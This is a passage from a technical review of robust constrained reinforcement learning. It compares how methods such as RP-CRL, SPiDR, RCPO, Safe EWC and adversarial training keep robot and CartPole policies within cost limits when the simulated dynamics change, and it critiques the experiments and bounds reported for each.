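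The change in gravity is also fairly mild, judging by the equations of motion that Mukhopadhyay and colleagues use. At a tilt of 12 degrees, where an attempt ends, the cart's full force of 10 pushes the pole upright 4.4 times as hard as normal gravity pulls it down. If gravity rises by two standard deviations, to 13.8, the ratio is still 3.1. Without control, a small tilt doubles in about 9 steps under normal gravity and about 7 under the stronger gravity, so an agent with good reactions has time to respond in both cases.

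The description omits when the random amount changes, which also affects how hard the test was. If the simulator draws a new value for each episode, the agent has to cope with unusual gravity throughout. If it draws one at every step, high and low values largely cancel out, and the average over 9 steps has a standard deviation of only about 0.7.

A peak cost below the limit may hide some failures if it is an average over runs, as is common in such plots. A fall before step 450 costs 10, so a policy that drops the pole in 15 per cent of its runs and otherwise never leaves the safe zone would have an average peak of 1.5, which is under the limit. In a single run, a peak below 2 would rule out an early fall. RP-CRL's peak of zero rules out early falls even if it is an average, because costs are never negative and can average zero only if all of them are zero.

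Mukhopadhyay and colleagues ran two further CartPole experiments with RP-CRL. In one, they used a new cost function that also penalises tilts above 8 degrees and rises as the agent nears failure, with a limit of 0.5. In the other, they trained with the larger gravity perturbation, which has a standard deviation of 2. RP-CRL learned to keep the peak cost below the limit in both. These results come from training, so they show that RP-CRL can learn under disturbances of this size, but the agent was not tested on changes it had not met in training.

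### Simulated robots with a limit on torque

The remaining tests use robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The first version of the paper by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues covers four of these robots: Ant (which has four legs), HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner), Humanoid, and Swimmer (a chain of segments that moves through a fluid). It compares RP-CRL with SO trained in an unperturbed simulator.

| Robot | Cost of a step | Perturbation in RP-CRL's training | Perturbation in the test |
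|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Largest torque, as far as it exceeds 0.5 | Gravity, up to 0.7 | Gravity, up to 2.0 |
| HalfCheetah | Largest torque, as far as it exceeds 0.5 | Gravity, up to 2.0 | Gravity, up to 2.0 |
| Humanoid | Sum of squared actions | Gravity, up to 0.7 | Gravity, up to 2.0 |
| Swimmer | Largest torque, as far as it exceeds 0.5 | Viscosity, up to 0.7 | Viscosity, up to 2.0 |

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues write that RP-CRL performed better under the perturbed dynamics and stayed safe more persistently than the non-robust version. Their text gives no reward, cost or limit for any of the four robots, so only the plots show which robots, if any, exceeded the limit and by how much. They also write that RP-CRL kept to the limit more consistently during training. If the unperturbed SO agent was already exceeding the limit in its own simulator, the changed dynamics are not the only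 cause of its higher cost in the test.

The revised version gives a limit of 0.1 for HalfCheetah. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues again report that RP-CRL is safe under perturbation, while SO trained without perturbation is not. This is the most direct report of SO failing after a change, because both agents use the same formula. It is also a weak test of how far RP-CRL's safety extends, since the test perturbations were milder than those in its training. Even in the first version, where Mukhopadhyay and colleagues describe the test perturbations as stronger, the HalfCheetah range was the same in training and testing. RP-CRL was therefore never tested on a HalfCheetah outside its training range, whereas the SO agent had not been trained with altered gravity.

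The way cost is defined restricts what these results can show about safety, because a designer could meet the cost limits without a robust method, or even a constrained one. HalfCheetah's cost depends only on the torques that the policy chooses. If the designer capped every torque at 0.5 before sending it to the motors, the cost would be zero under any gravity, on any surface and with any payload. A cap of 0.6 would let the cost reach the limit of 0.1 but not exceed it. The same cap works for Ant and Swimmer, and for Humanoid the designer could scale down all the actions whenever the sum of their squares was too high.

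Gravity affects such a cost only indirectly, by bringing the robot into positions and speeds that were rare in training, where the network may output larger torques. The experiment therefore measures how the network behaves in unfamiliar states. The environment also directly affects the cost of a collision or a fall, because the same action can be safe under one set of dynamics and harmful under another. A limit on impact force or on the robot's speed would have tested this direct effect.

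Randomness in the policy can also raise the peak cost. In CartPole, the policy samples its force from a normal distribution, and the agents for the MuJoCo robots may do the same. HalfCheetah has six joints and normally runs for 1,000 steps, so an episode contains 6,000 torques. If each varies independently around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, the largest will typically be about 0.39 in absolute value. With a standard deviation of 0.2, it will be about 0.78, which breaks the limit of 0.1 even before gravity changes. An agent that became less random during training would have a lower peak cost in every environment. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues do not state whether they switched the randomness off for the test, so part of the difference between the two agents could come from how random they are rather than from any ability to cope with altered gravity.

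## What keeps cost below the limit in a changed environment, and at what price?

Policies trained with SO, Lagrangian and CPO-type methods all break their cost limits when the environment changes, because training pushes the cost up to the limit in one simulator and leaves little margin below it.

### Other methods in altered environments

The most direct test is to freeze a trained policy and alter the simulator. Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, trained a Lagrangian agent on ten tasks with a cart and pole, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot. Once the agent had learned to meet its cost limit in each task, they changed one physical property at a time, such as the length of the pole. The further the property moved from its training value, the further the cost rose above the limit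 and the lower the reward fell.

In a second experiment, agents performed six tasks under conditions absent from training. Two Lagrangian agents, built on different learning algorithms, exceeded their limits on average cost per step by a mean of 0.18 and 0.19. The limits were 0.1 or 0.115 in the four tasks described in detail, so the mean excess was larger than these limits.

The evidence for CPO-type methods comes from *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2024), which compared PCPO, the variant of CPO with a projection step, with a robust method on three small problems. The constraint was that a benefit must stay above a threshold. PCPO missed the threshold in a gambling game and in Frozen-lake, and met it in the third problem, where every method did. A robust method that ignored the constraint missed the threshold in the same two problems, so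 robustness alone does not ensure that a constraint is met.

False sensor readings can have a similar effect even if the physics stays the same. In *TCRL*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker to distort the observations of an agent steering a ball. Under attack, PPO with a Lagrange multiplier had an average cost of 75.4, compared with 3.8 for their method. Their extended abstract does not report the cost without the attack, so it is unclear how much of the 75.4 the attack caused.

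In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) let agents keep learning while the environment changed abruptly. In one test, the two-legged runner HalfCheetah lost or regained its front or back leg every million steps. Each step taken above a speed limit added 1 to the cost. In another, a robot arm switched between closing a faucet, pushing a button and closing a drawer, and each step added the tilt of a nearby coffee mug, in degrees, to the cost. The table shows the average total cost each time a task came up. Safe EWC is their own method, described below.

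| Algorithm | Runner: reward | Runner: cost | Arm: success rate | Arm: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 2,079 | 7,368 | 89% | 112,210 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 496 | 85% | 68,818 |
| PPO with multiplier | 1,554 | 831 | 12% | 55,758 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 393 | 14% | 25,014 |

CPO's cost jumped when the arm switched from the faucet to the button, and again when the button task returned later, although the rule about the mug stayed the same. Coursey and colleagues conclude that CPO forgets its safety constraint when the task changes. The runner is an easier test because only speed has a cost, and an agent that runs badly after losing a leg is also slow. Since all these agents kept learning, the totals measure the cost of adapting to a change, not the cost of a frozen policy. The arm's costs also vary widely, and CPO's standard deviation of about 92,000 is larger than its mean.

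### Training in randomised simulators

The simplest remedy is domain randomisation, which trains a policy in many simulators at once, each with its own friction, mass or motor strength drawn from a chosen range. RP-CRL, the peak-cost version of SO, gets part of its robustness this way. The designer has to guess a range that includes the real environment.

Domain randomisation can exceed the cost limit even when the training range includes the real environment. It usually limits the average cost over all simulators, so low costs in mild ones can offset high costs in harsh ones. Suppose the agent in the two-action problem trains with doors whose probability of jamming is drawn uniformly from 0 to 0.5. The average peak value meets the limit of 0.4 when the agent tries to exit with probability 0.245. If the real door jams half the time, the peak value is 0.424, which is lower than the 0.440 of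 the policy trained only with a working door but still 6 per cent over the limit. The policy stays within the limit only if the door jams on at most about a quarter of attempts, which covers half the training range. If the door never jams, the reward is 21.9 instead of 25.7.

*SPiDR* includes tests on two real robots. A remote-controlled car had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or leaving its arena, and harder collisions incurred a higher cost. A Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, had to follow commands to walk and turn. It incurred a cost of 1 for each step in which a joint came close to the end of its range. The policies were trained entirely in simulation, then run five times on the car and ten times on the Go1. Policies trained with domain randomisation met the cost limit in simulation but greatly exceeded it on both robots.

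In a simulated version of the car, the throttle parameter, which controls how fast the car can drive, had a default range of 0.4 to 0.6. Widening that range to 0.1–0.9 did not keep the policy's cost below the limit in the test simulator.

### Adding a cost for uncertainty

The SPiDR method keeps domain randomisation but makes the agent avoid situations in which the simulators disagree. At every step, several simulators predict the next state from the same state and action. The agent then trains with the cost

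c(s,a) + w · v(s,a),

where v is the variance of the predictions, summed over all components of the state, and w is a weight that the designer chooses. Suppose the simulators disagree only about the car's position along one axis, and their predictions have a standard deviation of 0.1. Then v is 0.01, and a weight of 45 adds 0.45 to the cost of that step.

The safety argument relies on a bound, similar to the simulation lemma, on how far the real cost can exceed the average simulated cost. This bound grows with the distance between the simulators' dynamics and the real ones. If the added cost is at least as large as the bound, a policy that meets the limit in training also meets it in reality. Measuring that distance requires real data, so the method uses disagreement between simulators as a substitute.

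This substitute misses errors that all the simulators share. If none of them models a loose wheel, their predictions may match and all be wrong. The proof rules this out by assuming that the real dynamics are close to the average of the simulators. In practice the method can tolerate some shared errors. In the simulated car task, the training simulators left out the forces between tyres and ground, and SPiDR still met the limit when the test included them.

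SPiDR stayed within the limit on both real robots, including with two different learning algorithms on the Go1, and gave up little reward. On the car, it earned more reward than domain randomisation because its slower driving kept it from overshooting the goal. On the Go1, the two methods lost about the same amount of reward when moved from simulation to reality. The tests needed at least eight simulators for the predictions, and using up to 32 added little to the training time. In other tasks, SPiDR could give up reward by avoiding states that are uncertain in simulation but safe in reality.

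The Go1 tests also included RAMU, a method by Queeney and Benosman that gives extra weight to bad outcomes among possible environments. With RAMU, the robot followed the commands in 12 per cent of trials and fell in the rest, while with SPiDR it completed every trial. However, RAMU trained in a single simulator with its default settings, so the result suggests that a walking robot needs randomised training, and is weaker evidence against RAMU's way of handling risk. On four simulated tasks, the two methods performed about equally well.

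SPiDR trains without real data, but the recommended procedure for choosing the weight w uses the real robot. The designer starts with a large weight and lowers it until the measured cost is close to the limit. The first run is safe only if the initial weight is large enough, and choosing such a weight requires knowing roughly how accurate the simulator is.

### Tightening the limit in advance

A designer can also train with a limit lower than the real one and hope that the difference covers any change in the environment. This needs no extra simulators. In the two-action problem, it works if the designer knows how often the door jams. For example, training with a working door and a limit of 0.344 produces the policy that is safe when the door jams half the time.

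Training with limits of 7.5 and 0 lowered the cost on the real car, but both policies still exceeded the real limit. The multiplier-based algorithm did not find a policy that met the limit of 0, so this failure may be due to the algorithm rather than the size of the margin.

The required margin can also be larger than the limit itself. In the tests by Mankowitz and colleagues, costs exceeded limits of about 0.1 by an average of 0.18 or 0.19. A margin big enough to cover that excess would make the training limit negative, which no policy can meet because costs cannot be negative.

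A uniform margin also restricts the agent where the simulator is accurate. Suppose a delivery robot has a cost limit of 2 and can choose between two routes. A corridor costs 1.9 in the simulator and in the real building. A ramp costs 1.5 in the simulator but 2.6 in reality, because the simulator models wet floors poorly. To rule out the ramp, the designer needs a training limit below 1.5, which also rules out the corridor. Adding a cost of 0.6 to the ramp alone would leave the corridor available. SPiDR can make this distinction, provided its simulators disagree about the ramp.

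### Training for the worst case

Robust methods train against the most harmful environment in a set instead of the average one. In the work of Mankowitz and colleagues, the agent acted only in the normal simulator, but at every step three altered simulators computed what would have happened next. The critic learned from the worst of these outcomes, and the Lagrange multiplier rose or fell with the worst-case cost.

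This method was applied to two standard control algorithms, D4PG and DMPO. The table shows averages over test conditions that the agents had not encountered in training. The highest possible reward is 1,000.

| What training protects | D4PG: reward | D4PG: excess cost | DMPO: reward | DMPO: excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 673 | 0.18 | 599 | 0.19 |
| Reward only | 708 | 0.17 | 686 | 0.19 |
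| Cost only | 684 | 0.11 | 674 | 0.12 |
| Reward and cost | 734 | 0.10 | 752 | 0.10 |

Protecting both reward and cost nearly halved the excess and raised the reward, but the average excess was still 0.10, about as large as the limits themselves. One likely reason is that the agent never ran a whole episode in an altered simulator, so it learned the effect of a single altered step but not the combined effect of hundreds in a row.

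Using the average outcome for reward and the worst one for cost gave almost the same result with D4PG, a reward of 723 and an excess of 0.12. This milder version did worse when the changes were large. Robust training was too cautious when the length of the walker's thigh changed. The cost stayed far below the limit, so the agents may have given up reward for safety they did not need.

These comparisons understate the reward lost to robustness, because they score every agent in a changed environment. A robust agent loses reward when the change does not happen, as in the two-action problem when the door works.

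Sun, He and colleagues built a robust version of CPO called RCPO. It adjusts the parameters of a simulated model to find, separately, the worst environment for reward and the worst one for the constraint. A trust-region step improves reward in the first, and a projection then restores the constraint in the second. RCPO met its threshold in all three small problems. In the gambling game, meeting the threshold reduced reward only a little, since RCPO earned close to what the robust method with no constraint did. On the apples-and-bombs task from the original CPO tests, with random noise added to the environment, RCPO met its limit and earned much more reward than CPO and PCPO.

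RCPO has a bound on how far one update can violate the constraint, but it is too loose to be useful. With two actions, γ = 0.99 and a divergence limit of 0.01, the bound allows a shortfall of at least 300,000, although the discounted benefit cannot exceed 100.

All these methods depend on the size of the uncertainty set, which designers usually choose by judgement. Bossens (2023), in *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, calculates it from data instead. For each state and action, the radius of the set is

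√( (2/n) · ln(2^S · S · |A| / q) ),

where n is the number of times the data include that action in that state, S is the number of states, |A| is the number of actions, and q is the accepted chance that the true environment lies outside the set. The radius limits the sum of all changes in probability, which is twice the total variation distance.

In the river-swimming task, which has six states and two actions, 100 observations of each state-action pair and q = 0.05 give a set in which up to 22 per cent of the probability can move. Narrowing this to 1 per cent takes about 48,000 observations of each pair. The data also have to come from the environment where the policy will run, and they do not reflect later wear or damage.

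### Training against an adversary

An adversary is a second agent that learns to make the environment difficult. Bossens's adversary chooses the next state, within the limits of the uncertainty set. It starts from the nominal environment and becomes harsher through small updates, which gives the agent time to learn ordinary behaviour first. In inventory management and navigation tasks with perturbed dynamics, the version with this adversary performed best overall of those Bossens compared.

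The adversary tries to lower the Lagrangian, which combines reward and cost, so it may not make the change that matters most for safety. For example, suppose an agent in the two-action problem exits with probability 0.2. A door that jams half the time raises the agent's peak value by 0.04, but also raises its reward by 12.2. Unless the Lagrange multiplier is above about 308, the Lagrangian is lower when the door works, so the adversary leaves it working and the agent never trains with a faulty door.

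In *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026) make the adversary part of the problem. They argue that a fixed uncertainty set cannot represent other people, who react to what the agent does. For instance, other drivers may block a car that merges aggressively or speed up if it hesitates.

Their algorithm, RHC-UCRL, learns a model of how the next state depends on both the agent's action and the adversary's. It uses several neural networks, whose disagreement indicates where data are scarce. The agent plans with the most favourable model that fits the data, and the adversary with the least favourable. Written for a cost, the agent's objective is

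maximise over π the minimum over adversaries of { R − K · max(0, Jc − b) }.

The term with the fixed weight K is a rectified penalty that, like FCPO's, applies only when cost is above the limit. Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh present this as a way to separate the reward problem from the safety problem, because the worst adversary can differ between the two.

The separation is incomplete because a single adversary still acts on the sum. In the two-action problem with K = 1,000, the best policy exits with probability 0.283 and exceeds the limit by 0.011 when the door jams half the time. If the excess were smaller, the adversary would choose a working door because that keeps the reward low. Like SO with a finite λ, the formula leaves a small violation that shrinks as the weight grows.

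The algorithm guarantees that average regret and average violation approach zero as the number of episodes grows, provided that the learned model's uncertainty estimates are accurate. But the bound contains a constant larger than 1 raised to the power of the episode length. The constant depends on how sensitive the system is to small changes. Even a constant of 1.1 would contribute a factor of about 5 × 10²⁰ for a 500-step episode.

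In the CartPole test, the adversary disturbed the speed of the cart and the rotation of the pole. The cost of a step was the cart's distance from the centre, and the limit for an episode was 30, an average distance of 0.06 over 500 steps. RHC-UCRL stayed below the limit and approached the maximum reward of 500 after about 4,000 episodes. A version without a constraint exceeded the limit from about episode 1,000 and earned slightly less reward. In a second task, keeping a pendulum upright, the unconstrained version earned more reward than RHC-UCRL but stayed over the limit.

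These results show that the penalty works, but not that an adversary is better than the alternatives. Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh left out SO, the epigraph method and RRPO because those methods use uncertainty sets. They also set K by hand, to 30 for CartPole and 50 for the pendulum.

Xu and colleagues address false sensor readings with TCRL, a method that does not train a full adversary. It estimates cost on the assumption that the agent will take the most harmful action that a distorted reading could provoke. It also makes the agent's rewards harder to predict, so an attacker cannot easily learn from them. In the tests, training with random noise lowered the cost under attack only from 75.4 to 72.8. Training alongside an attacker lowered it to 25.3 but reduced the reward from 631 to 522. TCRL had a cost of 3.8 and the highest reward, 709. The rewards varied widely between runs, so only the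 difference in cost is convincing.

### Adapting after deployment

Some changes are impossible to anticipate, and others develop slowly, such as the ageing of equipment, which Ma and colleagues mention. An agent that keeps learning can adjust to them, but it needs data from the changed environment and may exceed the limit for a while as it collects them. One way to reduce this risk, which *SPiDR* credits to Kaushik and colleagues, is to train a collection of policies in simulation and choose among them through cautious trials on the real robot.

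Adaptation is fastest when only the costs have changed, for example because an obstacle has moved. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026) train an agent to predict separately where its actions lead and what each place costs. Suppose an agent expects to spend three steps in one area and none in another. If a hazard with a cost of 1 per step moves from the first area to the second, the expected cost falls from 3 to 0, and the agent does not have to relearn where its actions lead. Their method, SafeDSR, applies the same idea to features learned by a neural network. They report that it adapts to new costs within a few interactions in a two-dimensional navigation task.

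The shortcut does not work if the floor becomes slippery or a motor weakens, because the agent's predictions of where it will go are then wrong too. Even when only the costs change, the old predictions are based on the agent following its old policy after the next action. A large change in costs therefore also requires some relearning of the predictions.

Safe EWC, by Coursey and colleagues, deals with changes in dynamics. It subtracts five times the cost from the reward and uses elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the network weights that mattered most in earlier tasks, so that the agent retains what it has learned. On the damaged runner, Safe EWC had lower cost and slightly higher reward than CPO. On the robot arm, it avoided CPO's jumps in cost when the task changed, but succeeded in only 14 per cent of attempts, compared with 85 per cent for CPO.

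The fixed penalty probably explains much of this difference. Each step above the runner's speed limit lowers the reward by 5, while each step with the mug on its side lowers it by 450. An arm that hardly moves avoids that larger penalty. Safe EWC also has no cost limit in its objective, so a designer cannot specify how much cost is acceptable.

Coursey and colleagues also tried adding the cost to the network's training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. Cost rose from 393 to 6,423, and the results match those of the version without any cost term to the last digit. The researchers suggest that the cost term was too weak, but a larger factor would not help. The recorded cost does not depend on the network's current weights, so adding it to the loss leaves the gradient unchanged.

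None of these tests required the agent to detect when the task had changed. A real robot would have to detect a worn joint or a slippery floor from its own data, and until it did, it would keep using the old policy, even if that policy now exceeded the cost limit.
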